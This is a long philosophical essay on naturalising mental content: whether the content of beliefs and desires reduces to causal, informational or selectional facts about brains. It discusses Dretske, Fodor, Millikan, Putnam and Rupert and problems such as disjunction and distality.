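# Can the Content of Beliefs and Desires Be Reduced to Causal Pathways in Neural Systems?

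## What is to be explained, and what a reduction would have to show

Beliefs and desires are mental states that are about things. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, for instance that Lima is the capital of Peru. A desire represents a way for the world to be, and inclines the person to make it that way. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a term Franz Brentano revived in 1874, and they call what a particular state represents its content. Few people now doubt that beliefs and desires depend on the brain, a physical system in which cells cause other cells to fire. Whether the content of a belief can be reduced to causal facts of this sort is a further question. Trying to show that it can, or at least to explain content in terms that the natural sciences could accept, is called naturalising content.

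An ordinary action contains most of what needs explaining. Maya gets hungry at her desk, walks to the kitchen and opens the fridge. She wants to eat, and she believes that there is leftover curry in the fridge. Both states have a physical side. Something in her brain functions as the belief and helps cause her to walk to the kitchen. Cognitive scientists call this physical item a vehicle. Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation* that the term is useful because it lets them discuss the item without deciding what content it carries, or whether it carries any. Proposed vehicles include single neurons, the activity of populations of neurons and their synchronised firing.

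The belief's content fixes its truth condition, which is how the world must be for the belief to be true. Here, there must be curry in the fridge. The desire's content fixes its satisfaction condition, which is how the world must come to be for the desire to be met. Here, Maya must eat. If the fridge is empty, the belief is false because it doesn't match the world. If Maya stays hungry, nothing is wrong with her desire, and the world would have to change to match it. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) uses the standard label for this contrast, "direction of fit", which is mind to world for beliefs and world to mind for desires.

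Now suppose that Maya's flatmate finished the curry last night. Maya's belief is false, but it is still about curry in the fridge and still explains why she opened the door. Any theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, where a state's content does not fit the world. A state that could not be false on a cloudy day would not be a belief that the day is sunny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) puts this point near the centre of the subject.

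This demand is awkward for a causal account. Curry that is not in the fridge cannot cause anything, the meal Maya wants has not happened yet, and people have beliefs about tree spirits, which do not exist. So if causal facts fix content, they must be facts that still hold when the thing represented is missing. Martínez illustrates the problem with a toy theory that nobody has held, on which a state represents whatever causes it. A white wall under a hidden red lamp may cause the same state as a red wall. The theory then implies that the state means "red, or white under a red lamp". That is true on both occasions, so the theory leaves no room for error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

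### Two questions about representation

What philosophers call the representational status question asks why Maya's brain state has any content at all. The content question asks why, given that it has some content, it is about curry in the fridge and not soup on the stove. Martínez's examples show how the two questions differ. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a certain location, and most researchers accept that they represent places; a theory must explain why they represent places and not days of the week. Hardly anyone thinks that the state of a single ion channel represents anything, though ion channels are also parts of the brain with causes and effects, so a theory must explain why it excludes them. Other cases, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signalling of bacteria, are disputed.

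With tree rings and sentences, it seems we can answer both questions by pointing to an interpreter. A forester can tell a tree's age from the rings in its stump, though nothing in the tree reads them. The English sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" means what it does because English speakers understand it that way. But understanding a sentence seems to consist in having a thought with the right content, and if that thought also needed an interpreter, the interpreter's thought would need another, and so on without end. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, draws the usual conclusion that some states must have their content without getting it from other contentful states. Philosophers call this original intentionality, and a reduction has to explain it.

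### Three readings of "causal pathways"

The claim that content reduces to causal pathways can mean several things. An internal reading includes only the pathways that run from the sense organs through the brain to the muscles. A world-involving reading adds the links between the brain and its surroundings, including the light that once travelled from the curry to Maya's eyes. A historical reading adds the process, evolution or learning, that selected those pathways for what they did.

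The internal reading fits most naturally with functionalism, which holds that a state is the belief or desire it is because of its causal role: what brings it about, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour results. Papineau's earlier chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* objects that such a role leaves out representation if it stays inside the body. Functionalists do use contents to make predictions, for example that Maya will go to the kitchen because she wants *food* and believes that going there will get her *food*. But Papineau replies that the contents serve only as labels in such predictions.

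The argument is easiest to follow if a content is treated as a set of possible worlds, that is, of complete ways things could be. The content of a desire for food is the set of worlds in which the person gets food. The content of the belief that going to the kitchen will bring food is the set of worlds in which going there does bring it. A functionalist can then predict action from how the two sets are related, roughly from whether one contains the other. A belief is true, or a desire satisfied, when the actual world belongs to its set, but the prediction does not depend on whether it does. A functionalist could predict Maya's movements equally well using any other system of labels with the same structure and the same ties to behaviour, even if the labels had nothing to do with food. Functionalism of this kind therefore describes the syntax of mental states but omits their semantics.

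*The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) gives another argument against the internal reading. In its thought experiment, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different, complicated chemical formula, shortened to XYZ. Around 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar1 lives on Earth at that time and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, and they have the same appearance, feelings and inner monologue. Even so, Oscar1 refers to H2O when he says "water", while Oscar2 refers to XYZ.

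Putnam argues that "water" already referred to different things before anyone knew the chemistry, because people introduce such a word by pointing to samples. The word applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers around here call water, and finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a long investigation. An English speaker of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, even though nobody could yet have detected the mistake.

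Human bodies are largely water, so Oscar2 could not literally be a physical duplicate of Oscar1, but Putnam has other cases that avoid this problem. He says he cannot tell an elm from a beech. If the words "elm" and "beech" were switched on Twin Earth, a molecule-for-molecule copy of Putnam there would mean beech by "elm". Putnam was writing about words, but the argument also applies to thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* says that Earth people think about H2O and their twins think about XYZ, though both would give the same description of what they have in mind. If that is right, two people can match in every internal pathway and still have beliefs about different things, so internal pathways alone do not fix content.

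Not everyone accepts this. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that about 26 per cent of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey accepted or leaned towards internalism about mental content, the view that what is inside the thinker determines that content. Some philosophers also use a notion of "narrow" content, which the two Oscars share, alongside the "wide" content on which they differ. Wide content, though, is what bears on whether a belief is true, and most reductionists have set out to explain wide content.

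Including things outside the head in the reduction does not by itself explain representation. Papineau remarks that being married, being popular and being solvent all involve things outside a person's head, and none of them represents anything. The reduction also has to pick out which causes of a belief and which effects of a desire determine content, because not all of them do. A plastic ice cream can cause the belief that there is an ice cream in front of you, and acting on a desire has many results that nobody wanted, such as the warm air that Maya's trip to the kitchen lets into the fridge. Papineau proposes to pick out the relevant causes and effects by appeal to selection. On his account, a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect for which some past process of selection favoured desires of that type, and a belief's truth condition is the circumstance whose presence accounts, in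 a similar way, for the selection of the belief. This is the historical reading of the reduction.

### What counts as a reduction

To reduce content is to say in non-mental terms what it is, as chemists do when they say that water is H2O. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls such statements theoretical definitions. Her other examples include consumption, which turned out to be several lung diseases, chiefly tuberculosis. People recognised water and consumption for centuries without knowing these definitions. In the same way, a theory that explains belief by natural selection does not imply that people who ascribe beliefs are thinking about natural selection, so it is no objection that people ascribed beliefs long before Darwin.

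Theoretical definitions must still agree with some of our ordinary judgements. A theory on which nothing we call water is water would be a theory of something else. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, holds theories of content to the same standard. A theory should not imply that people are usually badly wrong about what they and others think, unless it can explain the error convincingly. A theory on which every mental state has the content that Bozo is a clown is his example of one that fails.

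The requirement to use only non-mental terms is easy to break without noticing. For example, the proposal that a state represents whatever causes it in good viewing conditions assumes what it is meant to explain, because we have to know what the state represents before we can say which conditions are good. Plenty of light is good for recognising a tuba but not for recognising stars.

The claim that content depends on the brain is much weaker than a reduction. Anaesthetics and injuries show that thinking depends on brain activity. A philosopher can go further and hold that content supervenes on the physical, meaning that any two situations alike in every physical respect must be alike in content. One can accept all of this without knowing why one physical arrangement goes with a thought about curry and another with a thought about soup. Shea holds that a naturalistic theory must do more, by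 giving illuminating explanatory connections between content and properties that are not semantic, mental or normative. He does not insist on reduction, since many sciences deal in respectable properties that do not reduce to basic physics.

Correlation falls short for a different reason, which is that it leaves too many candidate contents. When certain neurons in the primary visual cortex fire faster, a horizontal line is more likely to be in view. Philosophers call this kind of reliable connection indication. But as Shea points out, any such state correlates with many conditions at once. A state that correlates roughly with predators may correlate more closely with a pattern of shadow on the retina, and the condition with the closest correlation is often not the plausible content. An experimenter who finds neurons that respond to food has found a possible vehicle and a possible content,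 but still needs a reason to assign that content to that vehicle.

### Selected functions and causal-role functions

A reduction has to explain how a belief can be mistaken, since an electric current is neither correct nor mistaken. It therefore needs some non-mental fact that sets a standard a state can fail to meet. Many reductionists look for this standard in biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, so a heart that does not pump is malfunctioning.

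Neander (1991) gave an influential formulation of this idea in *Functions as Selected Effects*. On her account, the function of an item X in an organism O is to do whatever earlier items of that type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that X expresses. Ancestral hearts did both by pumping, so pumping is the heart's function. A trait's function in this sense is its selected function.

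Neander defined function for physiology, but Maya did not inherit her belief about the curry, so other writers have widened the notion. Papineau counts learning as selection, as when a pigeon presses a bar because pressing it has brought food. Millikan, whose term is "proper function", lets a new item derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, so a belief nobody has had before can have a function because the belief-forming system has one. Without some such extension, selected functions might account for parts of perception but would hardly cover most of what people believe and want.

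A rival notion of function makes no reference to history. Cummins (1975) argues in *Functional Analysis* that stating a function helps explain how a system works, not why its parts are there. An analysis explains a system's capacity, such as an assembly line's capacity to turn out a product, by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts. A part's function, relative to that analysis, is the capacity of the part that the analysis uses to explain what the system can do. For example, the heart's function is to pump, relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes. Functions of this kind are called causal-role functions.

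A broken part can lose its causal-role function, but it keeps its selected function. Cummins says that if the function of something in a system is to pump, it "must be capable of pumping" there. A heart too diseased to pump therefore no longer has that causal-role function, and so cannot fail to perform it. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, gives the example of rain clouds, whose function within the water cycle is to produce rain, although there is no such thing as a malfunction in the water cycle. Selected function depends on what ancestral items did, which damage to the present item cannot change, so a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing.

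Cummins objects to bringing in history at all. He holds that what hearts do is causally irrelevant to why vertebrates have them, since an organism's genetic program explains their presence. Millikan answers that a thing can have more than one cause. If natural selection favoured hearts for pumping, then pumping affected whether some ancestors survived and reproduced, and so helps to explain why their descendants, and those descendants' hearts, exist. She seems to be right about this. She also accepts causal-role functions, and regards the historical and causal-role notions as legitimate answers to different questions.

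Some defenders of causal roles try to explain malfunction without appealing to history, by defining it as departure from what is statistically typical. But nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, and fertilising eggs is still what sperm are for. Others reply that biology doesn't need the notion of malfunction. Even if they are right about biology, a theory of content has to allow for error. A drawback of appealing to selected functions is that a perfect duplicate of Maya formed by chance (philosophers call such a being Swampman) would have none.

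Unlike a diseased heart, Maya's brain is working properly, and she is mistaken because the fridge has changed. Selected functions can also account for this kind of mistake. Millikan notes that an item may fail to perform its function simply because the conditions that helped its ancestors are absent. If the function of Maya's belief is to guide her to food by way of the fridge, it can do so only when there is food in the fridge, and tonight there is none. This allows for error but does not determine what the error is about. Biological traits usually have a series of functions, from immediate effects to remote ones, and Millikan doubts that there is ever such a thing as *the* function of a biological device. A state that leads Maya to curry also leads her to calories and then to survival, so a theory of content still has to explain why her belief is about the curry.

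## Content as a causal or informational link to the world

Maya's belief is about curry, although it also helps her get calories and survive. Perhaps the causes of beliefs, rather than their effects, can explain why hers is about curry in particular. On the simplest causal theory, Maya's brain state is about curry because curry causes states of that type. Philosophers who develop this idea usually assume that people think in mental symbols, physical items that can recur in many thoughts, and they try to explain what the simplest symbols refer to. The content of a whole belief or desire then depends on its symbols and how they combine. One account of Maya's symbol for curry would cover both her belief that there is curry in the fridge and her desire to eat some.

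### The case for a causal theory

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes natural from nonnatural meaning. A child's spots naturally mean measles only if the child has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus nonnaturally mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken and the bus is half empty. Beliefs are like the rings because they can be false. But Grice explains nonnatural meaning by people's intentions, which already have content, so causal theorists start from natural meaning instead. Smoke, for example, meant fire before anyone existed to notice it. These theorists hope to find what must be added to such a connection to make error possible.

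The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces recent interest in these theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. One puzzle is why a photograph is a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Likeness can't explain the difference, since the photograph looks just as much like Trudy. Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) adds that resemblance is symmetrical, whereas a thought can represent a tiger without the tiger representing the thought. However alike two tigers are, only one of them made a given set of tracks.

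Causal theories can also explain how people with very different opinions can think about the same thing. In *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Wallis reports Fodor's example of Aristotle, who believed that the stars circled the Earth on glassy spheres. On a causal theory, Aristotle's false belief was still about the stars because it was causally linked to them. The approach also fits how neuroscientists study the visual cortex, where they record from cells and look for the feature of the scene that correlates with their firing.

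According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stampe understands the link between mental content and the world as causal relations between individual things, Fred Dretske as a relation of information, and Fodor as laws that connect properties.

### Information and certainty

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the theory of his 1981 book. He defines information by probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

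P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, while P(s is F, given k alone) < 1.

Here k stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability of petrol is 1. The connection must also be lawful, so two telephones that always ring together by coincidence carry no information about each other.

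Since k refers to knowledge, the definition seems to bring in a mental state. Dretske says that repeated applications of the definition will remove the reference to knowledge, because we eventually reach information that depends on no earlier knowledge. In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino (2015) says he knows of nobody who has worked this out in detail.

Dretske has several reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a dog and 0.91 probable that it is brown. If these are independent, the probability of a brown dog is only about 0.83, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Similarly, every link in a chain of signals could meet the 0.9 threshold while the last signal carried no information about the event that started the chain. Dretske also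 connects information with knowledge, and someone who knows only that a ball came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

An obvious objection is that hardly anything in nature makes anything else certain. Dretske replies that we always work out such probabilities against a background we treat as fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly weaken, but engineers ignore that possibility when they read the needle. He concedes that the choice of background is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. Suppes (1983), in *Probability and Information*, still finds the requirement of certainty artificial, because the information people exchange in ordinary life and in science is usually partial. Scarantino points out that even if a doorbell's wires are sound, its ring doesn't make it certain that a visitor is at the door, because children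 sometimes ring and run away.

Dretskean information, like Grice's natural meaning, can't be false. A theory of belief therefore has to add something to it.

### Dogs, foxes and the disjunction problem

Suppose that D is a pattern of firing in someone's brain, and that D seems to be her mental symbol for dogs. Over some period D occurs 100 times. Dogs cause it 95 times, and foxes in poor light cause it 5 times. If we take these frequencies as probabilities, then

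P(dog, given D) = 0.95
P(fox, given D) = 0.05
P(dog or fox, given D) = 1.

By Dretske's definition, D carries the information that a dog or a fox is present, but not the information that a dog is present. If D means what it carries information about, it means *dog or fox*, and she was right on the five occasions when she seemed to mistake a fox for a dog. This is the disjunction problem again, and Fodor argues that it arises for any theory on which a state represents whatever it correlates with best.

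Lowering the threshold to 0.9 allows *dog*, but also *dog or fox*, since a disjunction is never less probable than one of its parts. Requiring D to mean the most specific thing that passes the threshold would exclude *dog or fox*, but it could also exclude *dog*. Suppose that 3 of the 95 dogs were poodles and another 3 were Dalmatians. *Dog other than a poodle* and *dog other than a Dalmatian* would then both pass, at 0.92, and both are more specific than *dog*. Leaving out both breeds gives 0.89, which is too low, so the rule yields rival contents.

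Scarantino sets no threshold and holds that a signal carries information about a condition whenever it changes that condition's probability, relative to some background data. This works well for alarm calls and facial expressions, which rarely make anything certain, but it makes the present problem worse. If foxes are nearby 1 per cent of the time in general and 5 per cent of the time when D fires, D carries information about foxes as well. Scarantino counts the support that a signal gives to every possible state of affairs as part of its informational content, whereas the content of a belief must be much narrower.

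D might have other unwanted causes besides foxes, such as LSD or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" Someone who thinks of a dog on hearing that question has made no mistake. The encyclopedia's notes therefore point out that the disjunction problem can arise even without a false belief.

Dretske's solution in 1981 was that a period of learning fixes the content. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later says "bird" on seeing an aeroplane, the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so the child's belief is false.

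Fodor replies that there is no point at which learning stops and use begins, and that the proposal fails even if there is one. If a fox triggers D the day after training ends, a fox would have triggered it the day before, had one come along. Dretske can't dismiss this as hypothetical, because information in his sense depends on what would happen as well as on what does. So the training connected D with anything that is a dog or a fox. Adding that the teacher would have corrected the response to the fox might help, but it makes the content of D depend on what the teacher meant to teach, which is itself a mental content. Dretske's later theory gives learning a different role, which is to recruit a state because of what it indicates.

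### Normal conditions

Another way to exclude the foxes is to count only what causes D under normal conditions. Stampe applied this idea to tree rings. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so the rings represent its age, even though a drought may make the count wrong. Similarly, foxes trigger D only in poor light, and stimulation by an electrode is also abnormal, so neither is part of D's content.

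But the appeal to normal conditions seems to work only for things that have a purpose. The height of the column in a thermometer depends on the air temperature and also on there being a vacuum in the tube. We treat the vacuum as a background condition because we know that thermometers are for measuring temperature, a purpose they get from people's intentions. Fodor compares this with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies slightly with the air temperature and with his body temperature. If either stays fixed, the diameter varies with the other, and there is no reason to say that it represents one while the other is a background condition.

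Even an agreed list of normal conditions would leave too many causes that could be D's content. When a dog triggers D in good light, so does the pattern of light that the dog casts on the retina. A causal theorist must also explain why D, if it means *dog* in daylight, doesn't mean *dog or fox* at dusk, when both animals cause it. Wallis makes a similar point using the ideal gas law. Physicists stop relying on the law at very high pressures, where its assumptions no longer hold. But a causal theorist has to carry the content that D has in good conditions over to bad ones, because a fox that triggers D at dusk causes a mistake only if D still means *dog*.

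Not all errors come from bad conditions. Wallis describes an illusion in which people judge one area of purple to be darker than another of the same colour. The visual system pools signals from several cells in the retina, which usually reduces error but in this case causes it. In 1984 Fodor concluded that a causal theory would have to rely on natural purposes and accept that there is no misrepresentation in normal circumstances, but by 1987 he had a different proposal.

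### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's new idea was that foxes trigger D only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger D whether or not foxes did. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the theory as a set of conditions. Applied to the present case, D means *dog* if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause D;
2. whenever things other than dogs actually cause D, their doing so depends on dogs' causing D, and dogs' causing D does not depend on it in turn;
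3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of which connection came first.

Dogs reliably cause D, so the case meets condition 1. It also meets condition 2. If dogs lost their power to cause D, foxes would lose it too, since they cause D only when she takes them for dogs. If she learned to tell the animals apart, foxes would no longer cause D, but dogs still would. The same kind of dependence rules out *dog or fox* as the meaning of D, since the law that dogs or foxes cause D depends on the law that dogs do, and not the other way round. The frequencies no longer matter, so if she moved to a town full of foxes, and foxes came to cause D 95 times in 100, D would still mean *dog* as long as the dependence remained.

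Condition 3 excludes cases where one connection only developed from an earlier one. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell because food had made them salivate before, but salivating does not mean *food*.

The theory is ingenious, and it deals with the Fido question as easily as with the fox. Whether the dependence really exists is less clear. In *Covariance II*, Cummins (1989) argues, using mice and shrews as his example, that it appears only if we break the two connections to the symbol in different places. In our case, both dogs and foxes trigger D by looking doglike. For foxes to stop triggering D when dogs do, we have to suppose that a doglike look no longer triggers D. But if dogs stopped triggering D because a disease changed how they look, foxes would go on triggering it. For foxes alone to stop triggering D, we have to suppose that they stop looking doglike. Cummins admits that he has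 no decisive objection to a theory that specifies a different break for each case, but he doubts that anything so contrived explains why D means *dog*. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* adds that Fodor can't confine himself to hypothetical cases that meet his conditions, since what matters is whether the laws governing real people's symbols meet them.

### Electrodes, retinas and jade

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, raised the problem of electrodes in 1994. An electrode among the right neurons would trigger D even if dogs couldn't, so its power to trigger D doesn't depend on dogs, and condition 2 fails. The word "actually" partly protects Fodor's theory from this objection, because most people never have an electrode in their brain. But a patient whose surgeon had once triggered D this way would no longer meet the conditions for thinking about dogs.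 Fodor presents his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary, so the patient might still think about dogs, but the theory wouldn't explain how.

The senses pose a harder problem for Fodor's theory, because every normal person has them. Suppose that dogs could trigger D only through one pattern of light on the retina, L. If L stopped triggering D, dogs would stop triggering it too. If dogs changed their appearance, they would stop triggering D, but L would still trigger it. The connection between dogs and D therefore depends on the connection between L and D, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions D means L.

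Dogs look different from different angles, and they also bark, so D doesn't depend on any single pattern. But this seems only to replace one problem with another. If we changed how dogs look and sound, dogs would no longer trigger D, but every one of the old patterns still would. There would then be no law on which all the others depend. Fodor gave two reasons for denying that symbols mean sensory stimulations, but Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. The general difficulty, called the distality problem, also affects other causal theories.

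A different problem arises with jade, a name people gave to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, before chemists could distinguish them. Suppose both minerals trigger a symbol J. Anything that stopped one from triggering J would also have stopped the other. Because each connection depends on the other, J means neither mineral. According to the encyclopedia, J can't mean *jade* either, because the connection between jade and J would also fail if either mineral's connection to J did.

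Dretske would accept a disjunction in cases like this. According to Fodor, Dretske discusses someone whose planet has both H2O and Putnam's XYZ, but who learned about water only from samples of XYZ. Dretske holds that when this person believes something is water, they believe it is either H2O or XYZ. This view is consistent, but it implies that nobody can think about just one of two local substances they can't tell apart, however they learned the word.

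### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

D is a neurochemical event that many things might cause, so we need to explain why foxes can cause it only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that D means *dog* and people sometimes mistake foxes for dogs. Several critics, including Adams and Aizawa, object that this is circular, because the dependence of the fox link on the dog link was supposed to explain why D means *dog*.

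Cummins makes a similar objection with a different argument. Many dogs never trigger D because the thinker never notices them. For D to mean *dog*, and not just the dogs that do trigger it, the others would have to trigger it if they had a fair chance. But a fair chance seems to include the thinker paying attention and drawing the right inferences, and inferences have content.

Cummins quotes a 1987 reply by Fodor about protons, which people can detect only with a good deal of inference. Fodor says that a symbol can still mean *proton* if a mechanism that responds specifically to the traces protons leave makes the symbol correlate reliably with protons. The mechanism may work by inference, but the condition doesn't mention inference or content. Cummins answers with an analogy. If we say that caloric is whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove, we have picked something out but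 haven't explained what it is.

Fodor seems to be right that his conditions are not circular as he states them. But he needs some fact, other than a fact about meaning, that makes them true. The best candidate is that dogs and foxes trigger D through the same doglike look. But then D's connections to dogs and to foxes both depend on its connection to the look, which again implies that D means the look.

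### Rupert's best test theory

Dretske's theory uses the probability of a dog given D, whereas Robert Rupert's, published in 1999, uses the probability of D given an encounter with a dog. Suppose that a person has met 100 dogs, 95 of which triggered D, and 50 foxes, 5 of which did. The probability is 0.95 for dogs, 0.10 for foxes, and about 0.67 (100 out of 150) for the two together, so the disjunction *dog or fox* now scores lower than *dog*. Only actual encounters count, so the fact that an electrode could trigger D is irrelevant for people who have never had one.

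Rupert limits the theory to natural kinds, such as biological species and chemical substances. Without this restriction, *dog in good light* would probably score higher than *dog*, and the patterns that dogs produce on the retina would score at least as high. Even with it, some odd results may remain. According to the encyclopedia, the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" might make a child think of pigs more reliably than pigs do, and particular sentences may count as a natural kind. The theory also doesn't apply to Maya's belief, because leftover curry isn't a natural kind.

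### Contents that cause nothing

People also think about things that have never caused anything. Fodor can say that a law connects the property of being a unicorn with the symbol for unicorns, even though there are no unicorns. He can't say this about Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once wrongly believed in, because laws connect properties and Vulcan would have been an individual. It may be better to treat symbols for nonexistent things as complex. A symbol for unicorns might consist of symbols for a horse, a horn and the relation between them, each with ordinary causes.

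Thoughts about numbers are harder for causal theories to explain, because numbers and functions such as addition, if they exist at all, do not cause anything. Causal theorists usually grant that symbols for such things get their content in some other way, perhaps from their role in reasoning. This is reasonable, but it leaves much of human thought outside the theory.

If Maya believes that it will rain tomorrow, tomorrow's rain did not cause her belief. An informational account handles this case better than a causal one. A barometer can carry information about coming weather because its reading and the weather both depend on present conditions. But Maya's belief might be false, so it can't get its content simply by carrying that information. It more plausibly gets its content from simpler symbols, such as one for rain, which past rain has often caused.

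The encyclopedia also describes a case from Angela Mendelovici in which the mental state does have a reliable cause. Someone might represent rocks as intrinsically heavy, with a weight that doesn't depend on where they are. Nothing is heavy in that way, but rocks on Earth would reliably cause this state, and it would explain why she expects a rock to be just as hard to lift on the Moon. If the state means whatever property of rocks reliably causes it, then she is not mistaken about rocks, and the state no longer explains her expectation.

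This approach can accommodate desires for things that haven't happened. Maya hasn't yet had the curry she wants, but curry has often caused her symbol for curry, and her desire contains that symbol. On this approach, what would satisfy her desire depends on what has caused its symbols, not on what the desire leads her to do.

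## Content as what learning recruited a state to indicate

On Fodor's and Rupert's theories, a symbol's content does not depend on what the symbol does after something triggers it, but in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske holds that these effects matter. He argues that a state inside an animal becomes a belief when learning gives it control over the animal's movements because of what it indicates. He hoped to explain both where a belief gets its content and how that content helps explain what the believer does.

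### How a state acquires a function

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Before the bird learns, a visual state, C, occurs when red pellets are in view. C therefore indicates red pellets, but it has no particular effect on the bird's behavior. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at a pellet and finds it good to eat. The reward strengthens the connection between C and pecking, and eventually the bird pecks whenever C occurs. The connection formed because C indicates red pellets. If C had occurred when pebbles were in view instead, pecking in response to it would have brought no reward.

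Dretske says that this process recruits C as a cause of pecking, and that this gives C the function of indicating red pellets. On his theory, a state with that function represents that red pellets are present. Because C now has content and helps control the bird's behavior, he counts it as a simple belief.

Dretske still requires certainty for indication, as he did in 1981, but he drops the reference to what the receiver knows. A state can't indicate something false, but it can fail to perform its function. If someone puts a red bead in front of the trained bird, C occurs and the bird pecks, even though C does not indicate a pellet this time. Indicating pellets is still C's function, just as pumping is still the function of a diseased heart, so the bird has mistaken the bead for a pellet.

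Fodor would object that a bead would also have triggered C during training, had there been one. Dretske can answer that indication may hold only locally. *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) reports Dretske's example of a doorbell, whose ring indicates a visitor in his neighbourhood but wouldn't in one where animals regularly pressed the button. Similarly, if there were no beads where the bird learned, C indicated pellets there.

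Dretske uses desires to explain why a food pellet rewards a hungry bird but not one that has just eaten its fill. Hunger makes food reinforcing: while the bird is hungry, getting food strengthens the connections that led to it. Thirst does the same for water. On Dretske's theory, a desire for an outcome makes that outcome reinforcing. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes such a desire as the tendency for links between inner states and movements to form when the movements bring the outcome about. Dretske calls these desires pure, to distinguish them from desires for things that a creature wants only because it believes they will help it get something else. Maya's desire to reach the kitchen is presumably of the second kind.

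A desire's content therefore depends on what the desire does, not on the past causes of a symbol inside it. But what reinforces the bird's pecking might be the pellet, its taste or a rise in blood sugar. The theory needs a reason to choose one of these, and it faces the same difficulty with beliefs.

### Too many things to indicate

Stich describes a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar that can deliver food. When the experimenter closes a switch, a light comes on and a second switch closes, connecting the bar to the food dispenser. A trained, hungry rat presses the bar as soon as it sees the light. Learning has recruited some state of the rat that indicates the light is on. But the same state also indicates that each switch is closed, the experimenter is in the lab, the city has electricity, and pressing the bar will bring food. Stich agrees that the state's function isn't to indicate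 the condition of the power grid, but he sees no way to choose among several of the other candidates.

Dretske's theory suggests a test, which is whether a given one of these correlations explains the learning, but this test seems to give the wrong answer. If the light had come on while the bar was disconnected, pressing would have brought no food, and the rat would not have learned to press. The rat learned because the bar worked, so the state would represent that pressing the bar will bring food. Most people would say it represents that the light is on.

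Stich also doubts that a state always indicates something definite. Monarch butterflies contain a foul-tasting substance, and a bird that has eaten one learns to avoid them. Viceroys look like monarchs but lack the substance. The state that makes a bird avoid these butterflies indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only a monarch or a viceroy where both species are common. Suppose that viceroys become steadily rarer from one end of the birds' range to the other. No point along the way marks where the content changes. When a bird in the middle avoids one of the few viceroys there, nothing seems to settle whether it has made a mistake.

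The butterfly example also suggests that certainty should not be required. If one butterfly in ten is a viceroy, a bird that avoids them all still spares itself nine foul meals for every harmless one it misses. The monarchs explain why the bird learned to avoid these butterflies, even though its state never guaranteed that a monarch was present. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

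### The distality problem

Dretske had already discussed a difficulty of this kind in his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*. His example was some ocean bacteria that thrive only where there is no oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which respond to magnetic north and so direct the bacteria down to the oxygen-free sediment on the ocean floor. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water that contains oxygen, which kills them.

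As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Dretske decided that this was not a clear case of misrepresentation, although it looks like a very simple one. The magnets have misrepresented the water above if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. The history of selection fits both descriptions because the magnets indicate oxygen-free conditions *by* indicating the direction of the field, so selection for one was also selection for the other.

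The distality problem, which also arises for Fodor's theory, is the general form of this difficulty. When someone sees a chair, the resulting brain state indicates the chair by indicating a pattern on the retina, so a process that recruited it for indicating the chair would also have recruited it for indicating the pattern. Yet people see a chair as a solid object some distance away, or they wouldn't walk over to sit on it. The rival contents here are links in a single causal chain, whereas with dogs and foxes they are two kinds of animal that might be standing in the same place.

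Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, explains Dretske's solution using a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. Either stimulus is enough to produce the same state, S, so it would be arbitrary to say that S represents the retinal image rather than the sound, or vice versa. Their common feature is that they come from the snake. Still, someone could insist that S represents *image or sound*.

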